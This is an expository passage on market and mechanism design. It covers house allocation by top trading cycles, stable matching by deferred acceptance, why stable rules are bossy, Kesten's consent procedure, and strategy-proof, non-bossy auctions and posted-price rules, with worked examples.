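An agent can report its favourite house first and its own house second, and a voluntary rule must then give it one of the two. Suppose agent 1 likes agent 2's house best, agent 2 likes agent 3's, and agent 3 likes agent 1's, and all three report this way. If one of them keeps its own house, the agent who wanted that house must also keep its own, and so on around the cycle. All three would then gain from trading, so an efficient rule must give them all their favourites.

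Now suppose the agents return to their true rankings, first one of them, then two, then all three. An agent who does so must still get its favourite, since otherwise it would gain by switching back to the short report. The next agent in the cycle then loses its own house, so if it still uses the short report, it must also get its favourite. The trade therefore still takes place when all three are truthful. This argument holds whatever the other agents report, so it also applies to the next cycle once these three have left.

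Top trading cycles can be extended to agents with indifferences by breaking each agent's ties in a fixed order, but the outcome may be inefficient. Suppose agent 1 likes its own house and agent 2's house equally, while agent 2 prefers agent 1's. If the order puts agent 1's own house first, agent 1 keeps it, although a swap would help agent 2 without hurting agent 1. Pycia and Ünver cite Ehlers (2002), who showed that no rule is both efficient and group strategy-proof if agents may be indifferent between any objects.

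In 2014, Ehlers showed that, up to differences that don't affect anyone's welfare, the top trading cycles rules with fixed tie-breaking are the only rules that are voluntary, strategy-proof, non-bossy, consistent and weakly efficient. Weak efficiency means that no other allocation is better for everybody. Consistency here applies only to groups that leave with exactly the houses they owned between them.

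This limited form of consistency does not by itself prevent one agent's report from deciding how another agent's ties are broken. Suppose agent 1 likes agent 2's house best, agent 2 likes the houses of agents 3 and 4 equally, and both of them like agent 1's house best. Agents 1 and 2 can trade with either agent 3 or agent 4, and agent 1 gets the same house either way. If agent 1's ranking of the houses of agents 3 and 4 decided between the two trades, agent 1 would be a boss. Non-bossiness excludes this, but consistency cannot exclude it by removing agent 1, because agent 1 trades in the same cycle as the agents it affects.

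In *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses*, Klaus shows that neither Ma's theorem nor Ehlers's extends to markets where some houses are identical and agents care only about the type of house they get. In her example with five agents, the first three own houses of type a and the last two own houses of type b.

Klaus starts from a top trading cycles rule with fixed tie-breaking and changes its allocation at a single profile, where every agent prefers the type they do not own. Only two of the three owners of type-a houses can switch to type b. The original rule lets agents 1 and 2 switch. Under the changed rule, agent 1 keeps its house and the other four agents trade in a single cycle.

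| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type owned | a | a | a | b | b |
| Type received under the original rule | b | b | a | a | a |
| Type received under the changed rule | a | b | b | a | a |

The rule is still group strategy-proof after this change. Agent 1 would keep its house even if it reported preferring type a, and the others would make the same trades. Any other agent who changed its report would keep a house of its own type and lose the one it wants. Klaus shows that the rule is also voluntary, efficient, non-bossy and consistent.

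But no fixed tie-breaking can give everybody the same welfare as this rule. When only agent 5 prefers to keep its own type, agent 1 gets agent 4's house, so agent 4 must rank agent 1's house first among those of type a. When only agent 4 prefers to keep its own type, agent 1 gets agent 5's house, so agent 5 must also rank agent 1's house first. When everybody wants to switch, both would then point to agent 1's house, and agent 1 would have to get a house of type b, which it does not get under the changed rule.

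Klaus explains that the proof of Ma's theorem breaks down because agents can report only a ranking of types. An agent cannot put the house it receives in first place and its own in second if either has an identical copy, since the copy would tie with it. Consistency does not help either, because the four agents in the cycle can leave only together.

A computer search found that, with two types of house, a counterexample for a fixed set of agents needs at least five agents. Whether one exists also depends on how many houses there are of each type. If four agents own houses of one type and the fifth owns the only house of the other, every voluntary, efficient and group strategy-proof rule gives the same welfare as top trading cycles with some fixed tie-breaking.

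## Matching with priorities and the conflict with stability

Under top trading cycles, an agent with the highest priority for an object can trade it to somebody with a low priority. Many school districts and hospitals want nobody to lose a place to a person with lower priority for it. Economists call this requirement stability, and it conflicts with non-bossiness.

### Deferred acceptance

Suppose three doctors are looking for jobs at three hospitals, each with one position.

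| | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Doctors d1 and d2 | h3, h2, h1 |
| Doctor d3 | h1, h2, h3 |
| Hospital h1 | d1, d2, d3 |
| Hospital h2 | accepts nobody |
| Hospital h3 | d3, d2, d1 |

A doctor and a hospital "block" a matching if both would rather have each other than what they have now. A hospital with an empty position would rather have any doctor it accepts than leave the position empty. A matching is stable if nobody has a partner they would refuse and no doctor and hospital block it.

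David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published deferred acceptance, a procedure for finding stable matchings, in 1962. Each doctor applies to their favourite hospital. Each hospital holds the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choices. A hospital drops the doctor it is holding if it prefers a new applicant. When no more applications arrive, each hospital hires the doctor it is holding.

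The outcome is stable because hospitals only replace a doctor with one they prefer. If a doctor would rather work at another hospital, they have already applied there, and that hospital has ended up with someone it ranks higher.

In the example, leaving out the applications to h2, the procedure runs as follows.

| Applications | Response |
|---|---|
| d1 and d2 apply to h3, and d3 applies to h1 | h3 holds d2 and rejects d1, and h1 holds d3 |
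| d1 applies to h1 | h1 holds d1 and rejects d3 |
| d3 applies to h3 | h3 holds d3 and rejects d2 |
| d2 applies to h1 | h1 keeps d1 and rejects d2 |

Doctors d1 and d3 get their last choices, h1 and h3, and d2 gets nothing. If d2 applies nowhere, d1 gets h3 and d3 gets h1, their first choices. Doctor d2 still gets nothing, so the rule is bossy. It is also inefficient for the doctors, since d1 and d3 would both gain from exchanging jobs in the first matching.

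Deferred acceptance gives every doctor the best hospital they could have in any stable matching. It is strategy-proof for doctors, and no other stable rule is. Duque-Rosas, Pereyra and Torres-Martínez (2024), in *Local non-bossiness*, credit the uniqueness result to Alcalde and Barberà (1994).

They also prove a limit on the rule's bossiness when schools admit several students each. A student who changes their report but stays at the same school cannot change who else attends it. Similarly, a student who has no place under either report cannot change who else is left without one. In the example, d2's report determines which jobs the other two get, but d2 is the only unemployed doctor in either case.

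### Why no stable rule is non-bossy

The rule that favours doctors is bossy, and so is every other stable rule if hospitals report their rankings too, as Kojima (2010) proved in *Impossibility of stable and nonbossy matching mechanisms*. The proof below follows *Bossiness*, a computer-checked version in the Archive of Formal Proofs. It compares three profiles that differ only in the reports of d2 and h2.

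| Report of d2 | Report of h2 | Stable matchings |
|---|---|---|
| h3, h2, h1 | accepts nobody | d1 and d3 get their last choices |
| applies nowhere | accepts nobody | d1 and d3 get their last choices, or both get their first |
| applies nowhere | d1, d2, d3 | d1 and d3 get their first choices |

At the original profile, d1 cannot have h3, because d2 and h3 would block. Since h1 ranks d1 first, d1 must then have h1, and since h3 ranks d3 first, d3 must have h3. This leaves d2 with nothing.

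If d2 applies nowhere and h2 accepts nobody, d1 and d3 must both have jobs in any stable matching, because an unemployed d1 would block with h1 and an unemployed d3 with h3. Both doctors can have their first choices, which is stable because neither wants to move, or both can have their last choices, which is stable because neither hospital wants a different doctor.

If h2 is willing to hire d1, the last-choice matching is no longer stable, because d1 prefers h2 to h1. The first-choice matching remains stable. No matching in which h2 hires someone is stable. If d1 worked at h2, h3 would need to have d3, or it would hire d1. But then h1 would be empty and d3 would move there. If d3 worked at h2, the same argument applies with d1 and d3 swapped.

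Now consider what a stable rule does when d2 applies nowhere and h2 accepts nobody.

- If it picks the first-choice matching, d2 is a boss. By applying, it would move d1 and d3 to their last choices and still get nothing.
- If it picks the last-choice matching, h2 is a boss. By becoming willing to hire, it would move d1 and d3 to their first choices and still have nobody.

Every stable rule is therefore bossy. *Bossiness* proves this in a more general model, in which a doctor and a hospital can also choose between different contracts. Matsubae (2010), in *Impossibility of Stable and Non-damaging bossy Matching Mechanism*, shows that stability also conflicts with a weaker property than non-bossiness.

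### When only one side reports

In the second case, the boss is a hospital. Kojima's theorem assumes that hospitals can change their reports, but a school's priorities often come from published rules about siblings or distance. If only the students submit rankings, an allocation rule can be both stable and non-bossy.

Afacan and Dur (2015), in *When Manipulations are Harm[less]ful?*, show that deferred acceptance has both properties if schools make the offers. Each school offers its seats to the students it ranks highest, and students hold their best offer. Every student ends up with the worst school they could have in any stable matching. In the example, h1 offers its job to d1 and h3 offers its job to d3 whether or not d2 applies anywhere, so d2 has no influence.

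But this version is not strategy-proof for the doctors, who receive the offers. Suppose d2 applies nowhere, so that d1 gets h1 and d3 gets h3. If d1 claims it would accept only h3, it turns down h1, which then makes an offer to d3. d3 leaves h3 for h1, and h3 hires d1.

This lie also helps d3. Afacan and Dur prove that no student can hurt another by misreporting without also hurting themselves. They also prove that this is the only stable and non-bossy rule whose outcome is the same whether or not a student who wants no school takes part.

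No stable rule can be both strategy-proof and non-bossy for doctors in the example, even if the hospitals' rankings are fixed. At the original profile, any stable rule gives d1 and d3 their last choices. Non-bossiness then requires the same outcome when d2 applies nowhere. But d1 could claim to accept only h3. The only stable matching would then give d3 its favourite, h1, and give d1 h3, so d1 would gain by lying.

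The same argument applies when doctors care about each other. Suppose that d2 cares first about its own job and then about whether its friend d1 is happy. A strategy-proof and stable rule must give d1 its first choice if d2 applies nowhere. So d2, who gets no job either way, does better by pretending not to want one. Duque-Rosas and colleagues find that the problem disappears if students care first about their own school and then only about who attends it with them. Deferred acceptance is then strategy-proof even though students report only their rankings of schools, because a student who stays at the same school cannot change their schoolmates by misreporting.

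### Acyclic priorities

Deferred acceptance is bossy in the example because the rejections form a cycle. Doctor d2 pushes d1 out of h3, d1 pushes d3 out of h1, and d3 pushes d2 out of h3. This is possible only because h3 ranks d3 above d2 and d2 above d1, while h1 ranks d1 above d3.

Ergin (2002) showed in *Efficient Resource Allocation on the Basis of Priorities* that this pattern causes the problem in general. When each school has one seat, priorities contain a cycle if one school ranks student i above j and j above k, while another ranks k above i. With several seats per school, a cycle also requires enough other students with high priority to fill the remaining seats. Priorities without cycles are called acyclic.

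Ergin proved that deferred acceptance is efficient for students if and only if priorities are acyclic. The rule is also group strategy-proof under exactly the same condition. Since it is always strategy-proof for students, it is also non-bossy exactly when priorities are acyclic.

A cycle is enough to cause trouble. Suppose i's favourite is the school that ranks k above i, k's favourite is the other school in the cycle, and each has the other's favourite as a second choice. Suppose also that j wants only k's favourite and no other student wants a place. Then j takes k's place, k takes i's, and i takes j's. Students i and k end up with their second choices because of j, who gets nothing.

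The example becomes acyclic if only the ranking of h3 changes, from d3, d2, d1 to d2, d1, d3. With the same doctors' rankings, h3 again keeps d2 and rejects d1, and d1 again displaces d3 from h1. But h3 now ranks d3 last, so d3 cannot displace d2. As a result, d2 gets h3, d1 gets h1 and d3 gets nothing. Nobody can gain without hurting somebody else, and d1 and d2 would get the same jobs if d3 applied nowhere.

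Ortega, Ziegler and colleagues (2024) note in *The Large and Likely Inefficiency of Stable Matching Mechanisms* that, with one seat per school, priorities are acyclic exactly when no student's rank differs by more than one between any two schools. A student who ranks first at one school and third at another forms a cycle with the two students ranked above them at the second school. In the cyclic example, d1 ranks first at h1 and third at h3, while in the acyclic one no doctor's rank differs by more than one place.

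Few sets of priorities are acyclic. For any ranking of 10 students at one school, only 89 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings at a second school avoid a cycle, or about 1 in 41,000. Acyclic priorities are close to a single ranking shared by all schools, and under a single ranking, deferred acceptance is a serial dictatorship.

Cycles also allow a more profitable strategy than bossiness alone. Suppose that in the original example d2 reports that it wants no job, so h3 hires d1. Because h3 prefers d2 to d1, d2 can then approach h3 and get its first choice instead of nothing. Kojima (2011), in *Robust stability in matching markets*, calls a rule robustly stable if it is stable, strategy-proof and immune to this kind of two-step strategy. Such a rule exists if and only if priorities are acyclic, in which case it is deferred acceptance.

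### How much stability costs

Ergin's theorem gives the conditions under which deferred acceptance can be inefficient, but not how often or by how much. Ortega and colleagues study markets with equal numbers of students and single-seat schools, where all rankings are random and independent. As the market grows, the share of students who could move to a school they prefer without hurting anybody approaches 100%, and almost all of them could move at the same time.

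Real markets are less extreme. *School Choice with Consent* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, 2024) cites a study of New York City's 2006–7 high school match, which found that about 4,300 eighth graders, a small share of the total, could have had a school they preferred without hurting others. In Ortega and colleagues' simulations, the gains remain large when schools' priorities are moderately similar, but not when they are highly similar and therefore closer to acyclic.

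Students without a place cannot be among those who gain, a result Ortega and colleagues credit to Alva and Manjunath. For example, any change that gave d2 a job would take one from d1 or d3.

### Asking the boss for consent

In *School Choice with Consent*, Kesten (2010) proposed a way to recover these gains. Students may consent in advance to waive a priority if it makes no difference to their own assignment. The procedure runs deferred acceptance and looks for students who cause someone else to be rejected from a school and are later rejected there themselves. If such a student has consented, it deletes that school from the student's list and runs deferred acceptance again.

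In the example, d2 causes d1's rejection from h3 and then loses h3 itself. If d2 has consented, the procedure deletes h3 from d2's list. This alone does not help, because d2 then applies to h1 and displaces d3, d3 displaces d1 from h3, and d1 displaces d2 from h1. So d2 must also waive its priority at h1. Once h1 is also deleted from its list, d2 applies nowhere, and d1 and d3 get their first choices.

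*A new perspective on Kesten's school choice with consent idea* (Tang and Yu, 2014) gives a simpler way to reach the same outcomes. The method removes the students whose places nobody else wants, along with those places, and runs deferred acceptance again for the rest. Here, d2 is removed immediately because it has no job and nobody else would prefer that to their own match.

The procedure turns d2's bossiness into an explicit choice. Given everybody's reported rankings, whether d2 consents affects the other doctors but not d2. The outcome is not stable in the usual sense, since d2 and h3 would still prefer each other to their assigned matches, but d2 has agreed to it.

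The procedure is not strategy-proof. Chen and Möller (2022), in *Regret Free Truth Telling in School Choice with Consent*, cite a theorem of Alva and Manjunath that deferred acceptance is the only strategy-proof rule under which every student always does at least as well as in some stable matching.

A small change to the example shows how d1 can exploit the procedure by misreporting its preferences. Suppose d1 would rather be unemployed than work anywhere but h3. If everyone is truthful, h3 keeps d2, h1 keeps d3, and d1 gets nothing. Nobody causes a rejection and then loses the place, so there is no priority to waive. But if d1 falsely reports its old ranking, h3, h2, h1, the procedure runs as in the original example. If d2 has consented, d1 gets h3 and d2 gets nothing.

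Once d1 has lied, d2 loses nothing by consenting, because it would be unemployed anyway. But without d2's consent, the lie would leave d1 at h1, which d1 likes less than being unemployed. So d1 benefits from lying only if d2 consents, and the lie makes d2 lose its favourite job. The guarantee that a waiver does no harm therefore holds only if the other reports stay the same.

Cerrone and colleagues tested whether people exploit the procedure in laboratory markets. Outcomes were more efficient than under deferred acceptance, and participants told the truth more often, even in markets where some of them could gain by lying. More than half consented to waive their priorities, and making consent the default did not increase that share. Making the waiver compulsory raised efficiency further but reduced the share of truthful participants. Cerrone and colleagues suggest that people may report truthfully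 because the procedure is too complicated to manipulate. If so, truthful reporting might not last where parents can get advice. Ortega and colleagues cite experiments from 2026 in which participants manipulated more often and the gains were harder to estimate.

The Flemish Ministry of Education took the first steps towards using the procedure in 2019. In the example, d1 and d3 could reach the same outcome more simply by swapping jobs after the match, but they would do so without asking d2. A court in Amsterdam ruled out such swaps between students because they would let a student with a bad lottery number bypass one with a better number. It added that students would list popular schools just to have something to trade.

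### Rules that give up stability

Immediate acceptance, also known as the Boston mechanism, uses priorities but makes every acceptance final. Students apply to their first choices, and each school admits the applicants with the highest priority. Rejected students then apply to their next choices, where they can get only the seats that are left.

In the example, h3 hires d2 and h1 hires d3 in the first round, and d1 gets nothing. This matching is not stable, because d1 and h1 would rather be matched with each other. The rule is also manipulable. If d1 ranks h1 first, h1 hires d1 instead of d3, and d3 gets nothing.

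*Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* gives immediate acceptance with a common priority order as an example of a rule that is non-bossy but not strategy-proof. Immediate acceptance is also non-bossy when schools have different priorities. Suppose that each school has one seat and a student gets the same school under two reports, but in a later round under one of them. Nobody else can have applied to that school before the later round, or the seat would have been gone. The timing of the student's admission therefore doesn't affect the others. The student's unsuccessful applications don't affect them either, because a school that rejects the student admits the same person it would have admitted without the application.

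Between immediate and deferred acceptance lies a family of rules that make acceptances final only after students have applied to their first e choices, then after the next e, and so on. Afacan and Dur report that China uses such rules for college admissions. For every finite e, some student can gain by lying at some profile, and they prove that any such gain hurts another student. If e is 2 or more, the rule can also be bossy. In the example, when the doctors leave h2 off their lists, all applications come before any acceptance becomes final, so d2 has the same influence as under deferred acceptance.

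Top trading cycles treats the highest priority at a hospital as ownership of its job. Doctor d1 therefore owns the job at h1, d3 owns the job at h3, and they trade. The outcome is the same as under Kesten's procedure, but d2 cannot affect it. The rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy, but it is not stable, because h3 prefers d2 to d1.

The table shows what each rule does at the original profile and which properties it has for the doctors when hospitals' rankings are fixed but may contain cycles. The entries assume that everybody consents under Kesten's procedure, except in the column on bossiness, which counts the decision to consent as part of a doctor's report.

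| Rule | d1, d2, d3 get | Stable | Strategy-proof | Non-bossy | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance, doctors apply | h1, nothing, h3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Deferred acceptance, hospitals make offers | h1, nothing, h3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Kesten's procedure | h3, nothing, h1 | no | no | no | yes |
| Immediate acceptance | nothing, h3, h1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Top trading cycles | h3, nothing, h1 | no | yes | yes | yes |

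Top trading cycles does not always make the doctors better off than deferred acceptance. If d1 wants only h3, deferred acceptance gives h3 to d2. Under top trading cycles, d1 still gets h3 by trading away h1, a job d1 never wanted, and d2 gets nothing, even though h3 is d2's favourite and ranks d2 above d1. According to Cerrone and colleagues, practitioners have viewed top trading cycles less favourably than deferred acceptance.

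## Auctions and other rules with payments

When allotments include payments, an agent can be bossy without affecting who gets the goods, by changing only what somebody else pays.

### The second-price auction

Suppose a seller has one object, which agents 1, 2 and 3 value at $10, $7 and $4. The winner's payoff is its value minus its payment, and a loser who pays nothing has a payoff of zero. In the second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961, each agent submits a sealed report of its value. The agent with the highest report wins and pays the second-highest report. If everyone reports truthfully, agent 1 wins and pays $7.

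The auction is strategy-proof because an agent's report determines whether the agent wins but not the price it pays if it wins. That price is the highest report among the other agents, so a truthful agent wins when it values the object at more than the price and loses when it values the object at less.

But agent 2 can change agent 1's price without winning.

| Agent 2 reports | Winner | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays |
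|---|---|---|---|
| $7 (truthful) | agent 1 | $7 | nothing |
| $3 | agent 1 | $4 | nothing |
| $9 | agent 1 | $9 | nothing |

The auction is therefore bossy. Suppose instead that the winner pays its own reported value and a fixed order of the agents settles ties. A loser who changes its report and still loses has no effect on the winner or the price. A winner who changes its report and still wins changes its own payment, so non-bossiness does not restrict what happens to the others. This rule is non-bossy but not strategy-proof. If agent 1 reports $7.01 instead of $10, it still wins and saves $2.99.

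### Hidden secondary goals

In the standard model, agent 2 has no reason to report $3, since it gets nothing either way. Paes Leme and colleagues consider agents who do have a weak reason, such as a broker who bids for two clients. The broker must get the best result for each client, but when two bids are equally good for one client, the broker may choose the one that helps the other.

Formally, each agent first compares outcomes by its own goods and payment. It considers what the others get and pay only if its own are the same, and it may then be generous, spiteful or anything else. The designer does not know or ask about these secondary goals.

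In a second-price auction between two agents who wish each other well and know each other's values, the agent with the lower value would bid zero so that the other wins and pays nothing. Truthful bidding by both is therefore not an equilibrium.

Truthful reporting is always a best choice for agents with secondary goals if and only if the rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy. Under such a rule, a lie cannot improve the liar's own allotment, and a lie that does not change it does not change anyone else's either. If the rule is not strategy-proof, some agent can gain by lying even without secondary goals. If it is bossy, some agent can change another's allotment without changing its own, and will do so if it has a secondary goal that favors the change.

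Randomisation can avoid the problem. Suppose the seller runs a second-price auction 99% of the time, and otherwise picks an agent at random and offers it the object at a random price between $0 and $20. Each agent's chance of winning rises with its report, so agent 2 would lose something by reporting $3 instead of $7. If an agent's allotment includes its chance of winning, the rule is non-bossy, because any change in an agent's report changes that chance. Paes Leme and colleagues point out that the seller can make the 1% as small as it likes, and so lose almost nothing by randomising. The method works because they assume that agents never accept even a tiny loss to pursue a secondary goal. Their other results concern rules without randomisation.

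### Why only posted prices remain

Under a strategy-proof and non-bossy rule, each agent's payment can depend only on who gets which goods. The second-price auction violates this because agent 1 wins the same object for $7 at one profile and for $4 at another.

The proof is short for a single object. Suppose the rule is also voluntary, meaning no truthful agent ends up with a negative payoff, and never pays agents money. Then losers pay nothing. Take any two profiles at which agent 1 wins.

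- At each profile, let the losers lower their reports to zero, one at a time. Under a strategy-proof rule, a loser who lowers its report still loses, and by non-bossiness nothing else changes.
- Then let agent 1 raise its report, if necessary, to the higher of its two original reports. It still wins and pays the same price, because otherwise it could gain by lying.
- Both sequences end at the same profile, so agent 1 paid the same price at both original profiles.

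The general theorem requires that, for any two possible valuations and any outcome, there is a third possible valuation under which that outcome's advantage over every alternative is at least as large as under either of the first two. Paes Leme and colleagues show that most of the standard models meet this condition.

Each agent that can ever win the single object therefore has one fixed price. We call an agent willing if its reported value is higher than its price. If only one agent is willing, that agent must win, which we can show by lowering the losers' reports to zero.

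If exactly two agents are willing, one of them must win. If neither won, one could lower its report to zero without changing the outcome, but the other would then be the only willing agent and should win. The winner does not depend on how far the two reports exceed the prices, so one agent of each pair always beats the other.

These comparisons cannot form a cycle. Suppose agent 1 beats agent 2, agent 2 beats agent 3 and agent 3 beats agent 1, and all three are willing. If agent 1 wins, agent 2 can lower its report to zero without changing the outcome. But then agent 1 wins against agent 3 alone, which contradicts agent 3 beating agent 1. The same argument applies if either of the others wins. If nobody wins, two of them can lower their reports to zero, which leaves a single willing agent without the object.

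The agents can therefore be ordered so that the object goes to the first one willing to buy it. This is a sequential posted-price rule, under which the seller approaches the agents in a fixed order and offers each the object at a price fixed in advance, until somebody accepts. Apart from what happens when an agent's value equals the price offered, these are the only strategy-proof, non-bossy and voluntary rules for selling one object.

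### What posted prices cost

Suppose the seller offers the object for $5, first to agent 2, then to agent 1, then to agent 3. Agent 2 values it at $7 and buys it, so agent 1, who values it at $10, never gets an offer. The total value created is $3 less than it would have been if agent 1 had received the object. Approaching agent 1 first would solve the problem for these values, but not if agent 1's value were $6 and agent 2's were $9. Raising the price to $11 would leave the object unsold.

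The loss is modest in a simple case with two agents whose values are independent and equally likely to be anything between $0 and $24. In a second-price auction, the object is worth $16 to the winner on average. The most efficient posted-price rule offers the object to one agent for $12 and, if that agent refuses, gives it to the other for free. The object is then worth $15 to its recipient on average, and a quarter of the time it goes to the agent who values it less.

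Revenue falls by a similar proportion. The best auction for the seller is a second-price auction with a $12 reserve price, the minimum that the winner must pay. It earns $10 on average, while the best posted prices, $15 for the first agent and $12 for the second, earn about $9.38.

With several identical objects, a non-bossy rule can do more than offer prices to one agent at a time. Paes Leme and colleagues give an example with three objects and three agents, each of whom wants one object and faces a price of $1. If all three are willing to pay, all three buy. If only two are willing, only one of them buys, with agent 1 chosen over agent 2, agent 2 over agent 3, and agent 3 over agent 1. This cycle would be impossible with a single object, but it is possible here because all three agents get an object when all are willing. The rule is strategy-proof, non-bossy and voluntary, though it sometimes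 withholds objects from willing buyers.

The theorem on payments also explains why, if any valuations are possible, a strategy-proof and non-bossy rule for choosing a hospital site must be dictatorial or limited to two outcomes. Since each site comes with a fixed list of payments, an agent can rank the sites by its value for each one minus its payment. The rule then works like a vote without money, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. Payments normally allow a strategy-proof rule to choose the site with the highest total value because each agent's payment can depend on the other agents' reports. Non-bossiness prevents this dependence whenever the site stays the same.

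### First-price auctions

Between 2017 and 2019, all the major online advertising exchanges, including Google's, replaced their second-price auctions with first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder pays its own bid. Pycia and Raghavan (2022), in *Non-bossiness and First-Price Auctions*, attribute this change to bidders' suspicions that others could manipulate the price. For example, if the two highest real bids in a second-price auction are $10 and $7, the seller could raise the winner's price from $7 to $9 by submitting a fake bid of $9.

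Pycia and Raghavan show that the first-price auction without a reserve price is essentially the only mechanism that is non-bossy, efficient in equilibrium, and voluntary for the buyers and the seller. Any other mechanism with these properties differs only in how bids are labelled or in the payments after a tie. In their model, each bidder's value is an independent draw from the same distribution, and bidders know only their own values. They study Bayesian Nash equilibria, in which each bidder's strategy maximizes its expected payoff, given the others' strategies and the probabilities of their values.

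The proof combines non-bossiness with a classic result about expected payments. For example, suppose the three agents' values are equally likely to be anything between $0 and $12. In the equilibrium of a first-price auction, each agent bids two-thirds of its value, so agent 1, whose value is $10, bids $6.67. If agent 1 wins a second-price auction instead, it pays the higher of the other two agents' values. Those values are equally likely to be anything below $10, so the payment also averages $6.67.

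All efficient auctions in which a bidder with a value of zero gets a payoff of zero give a bidder with a given value the same expected payoff. In a second-price auction, the winner's payment can vary with the losers' bids. Under a non-bossy rule it cannot, so the winner must pay the average amount every time, which is its bid in the first-price auction.

Among non-bossy auctions with voluntary participation, essentially only the first-price auction with the best reserve price gives the seller the highest possible revenue.

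These theorems are consistent with the one on posted prices because they require truthful behaviour to be optimal only on average. The first-price auction can be restated as a rule under which agents report their values and the winner pays two-thirds of its report. Truthful reporting is then an equilibrium, but it is not always an agent's best choice. If agent 1 knew that the others had reported $7 and $4, it would report just over $7 and pay about $4.67. Under a strategy-proof rule, truthful reporting would remain optimal even if an agent knew the others' reports.

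Efficiency in equilibrium also depends on all values coming from the same distribution. Otherwise, a bidder with a lower value may bid more aggressively and win. According to Jin and Lu's *Settling the Efficiency of the First-Price Auction*, the expected value of the object to the winner can fall to 1 − 1/e² (about 86.5%) of the best possible, but no lower.

Non-bossiness also does not prevent a loser from helping the winner in a first-price auction, because the definition holds the winner's bid fixed. If the agents know each other's values, agent 1 must bid about $7 to be sure of beating agent 2, but only about $4 if agent 2 promises to stay out. Agent 1 saves as much as in the second-price auction, but must now lower its own bid and trust agent 2's promise.

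### Who gets the goods

Allocation non-bossiness applies only to goods, not payments. If an agent's new report does not change which goods it gets, nobody else's goods may change either. The second-price auction satisfies this condition if a fixed order settles ties, since a loser who still loses cannot change the winner.

Mishra and Quadir (2014), in *Non-bossy single object auctions*, show that an auction must break ties carefully to be non-bossy. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 report $10, $10 and $8, and agent 1 wins the tie. If agent 3 raises its report to $9 and the auctioneer now favours agent 2, agent 3 has changed the winner without winning.

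Thomson sees no obvious logical relation in general between allocation non-bossiness and non-bossiness. For strategy-proof rules, however, allocation non-bossiness is the weaker condition. If two of an agent's reports give it the same goods, they must also give it the same payment, because otherwise the agent would always submit the report with the lower payment. Switching between the two reports therefore leaves the agent's whole allotment unchanged, so a non-bossy rule leaves everyone's goods and payments unchanged.

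Mishra and Quadir ask which ways of allocating one object are possible under strategy-proof rules with this weaker property. Here is a rule that lacks it. Agent 2 gets the object if its value is at least agent 1's, agent 1 gets it if its value is at least twice agent 2's, and otherwise the seller keeps it. With suitable payments, this rule is strategy-proof, because a winner who raises their report still wins. If agent 1 reports $1 and agent 2 reports $2, agent 2 wins. If agent 1 raises its report to $2.50, nobody wins, so agent 1 has prevented the sale without getting the object.

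They prove that a rule is allocation non-bossy and can be made strategy-proof with suitable payments if and only if it is "strongly rationalizable". This means that the rule always chooses the highest available possibility in a single ranking of possibilities such as "agent 1 wins with a value of $10", "agent 2 wins with a value of $7" and "the seller keeps the object". For each agent, winning with a higher value must rank above winning with a lower one.

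The example has no such ranking, because "agent 2 wins with a value of $2" would have to rank above "the seller keeps the object" at the first profile and below it at the second.

Under a mild continuity condition, scores can replace the ranking. The rule converts each agent's value into a score that never falls as the value rises. The agent with the highest score gets the object, unless all scores are negative. The winner pays the lowest value with which it would have won. The table shows the results of four such rules for agents with values of $10, $7 and $4.

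| Rule | Scores of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Winner and price | Can a loser change the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | 10, 7, 4 | agent 1, $7 | yes |
| Second-price auction with a reserve of $8 | 2, −1, −4 | agent 1, $8 | yes |
| Agent 2's value counts double | 10, 14, 4 | agent 2, $5 | yes |
| Posted price of $5, in the order 2, 1, 3 | 2, 3, −1 | agent 2, $5 | no |

The last two rules give the same result at this profile. But if agent 1 reports $8 instead of $10, agent 2's price falls to $4 under the rule that doubles agent 2's value and stays at $5 under the posted-price rule. Non-bossiness allows only scores for which the lowest value at which an agent wins never depends on the other agents' reports.

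The third rule is an affine maximiser. Such a rule gives each agent a weight and each possible allocation a fixed bonus, which may be negative, and chooses the allocation for which the weighted sum of the agents' values plus the bonus is highest. Roberts proved in 1979 that if there are at least three alternatives and agents may value them in any way, every strategy-proof rule that can choose each alternative is an affine maximiser.

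Roberts's theorem does not cover agents who care only about their own goods, because such agents cannot value two allocations differently if they get the same goods in both. Paes Leme and colleagues report that Nath and Sen (2015) reached Roberts's conclusion for such agents by adding allocation non-bossiness and some assumptions about the variety of possible allocations and valuations. With a single object, other rules remain possible. For example, a rule could give the object to the agent with the higher score, where agent 1's score is the square of its value and agent 2's score is its value.

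They also report a result of Mukherjee (2015) for the single-object case. Any strategy-proof, allocation non-bossy and anonymous rule must allocate the object as a second-price auction with a reserve price does. Mishra and Quadir's scores make this plausible, since anonymity gives all agents the same scoring function. The agent with the highest value then wins, provided that value is above the point where scores become non-negative.

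Paes Leme and colleagues doubt that allocation non-bossiness protects a rule from any particular kind of manipulation. It does not stop agent 2 from reducing agent 1's price. But it can help prevent bribery in special cases. *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains* (2015) shows that, when each agent has only two possible values and receives one unit or nothing, allocation non-bossiness is one of two conditions that together make a certain payment scheme bribe-proof.

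Raghavan (2020), in *Influence in private-goods allocation*, asks which agents should have influence, and what its effects should be, when a rule cannot avoid bossiness. In the second-price auction, influence is acyclic, meaning that it never runs in a circle. In the example, agent 2 can affect what agent 1 pays, but nothing agent 1 reports affects agent 2 as long as agent 1 wins.

### Equilibria with the wrong outcome

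Truthful reporting is always a best choice under a strategy-proof rule, but a false report may be equally good against particular reports from the other participants. This can produce additional Nash equilibria, some with bad outcomes.

Suppose only agents 1 and 2 take part in the second-price auction, with values of $10 and $7. If agent 1 reports $0 and agent 2 reports $12, agent 2 wins and pays nothing. Agent 1 could win only by paying $12, more than its $10 value, and agent 2 cannot do better than a free object. These reports are therefore a Nash equilibrium, although the object goes to the agent who values it less. The same is true whenever agent 1 reports less than $7 and agent 2 reports more than $10.

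In *Secure implementation*, Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) ask when a designer can find a game in which every agent has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do, and every Nash equilibrium leads to the outcome the rule prescribes. They prove that such a game exists if and only if the rule is strategy-proof and has a version of the rectangular property stated in terms of welfare.

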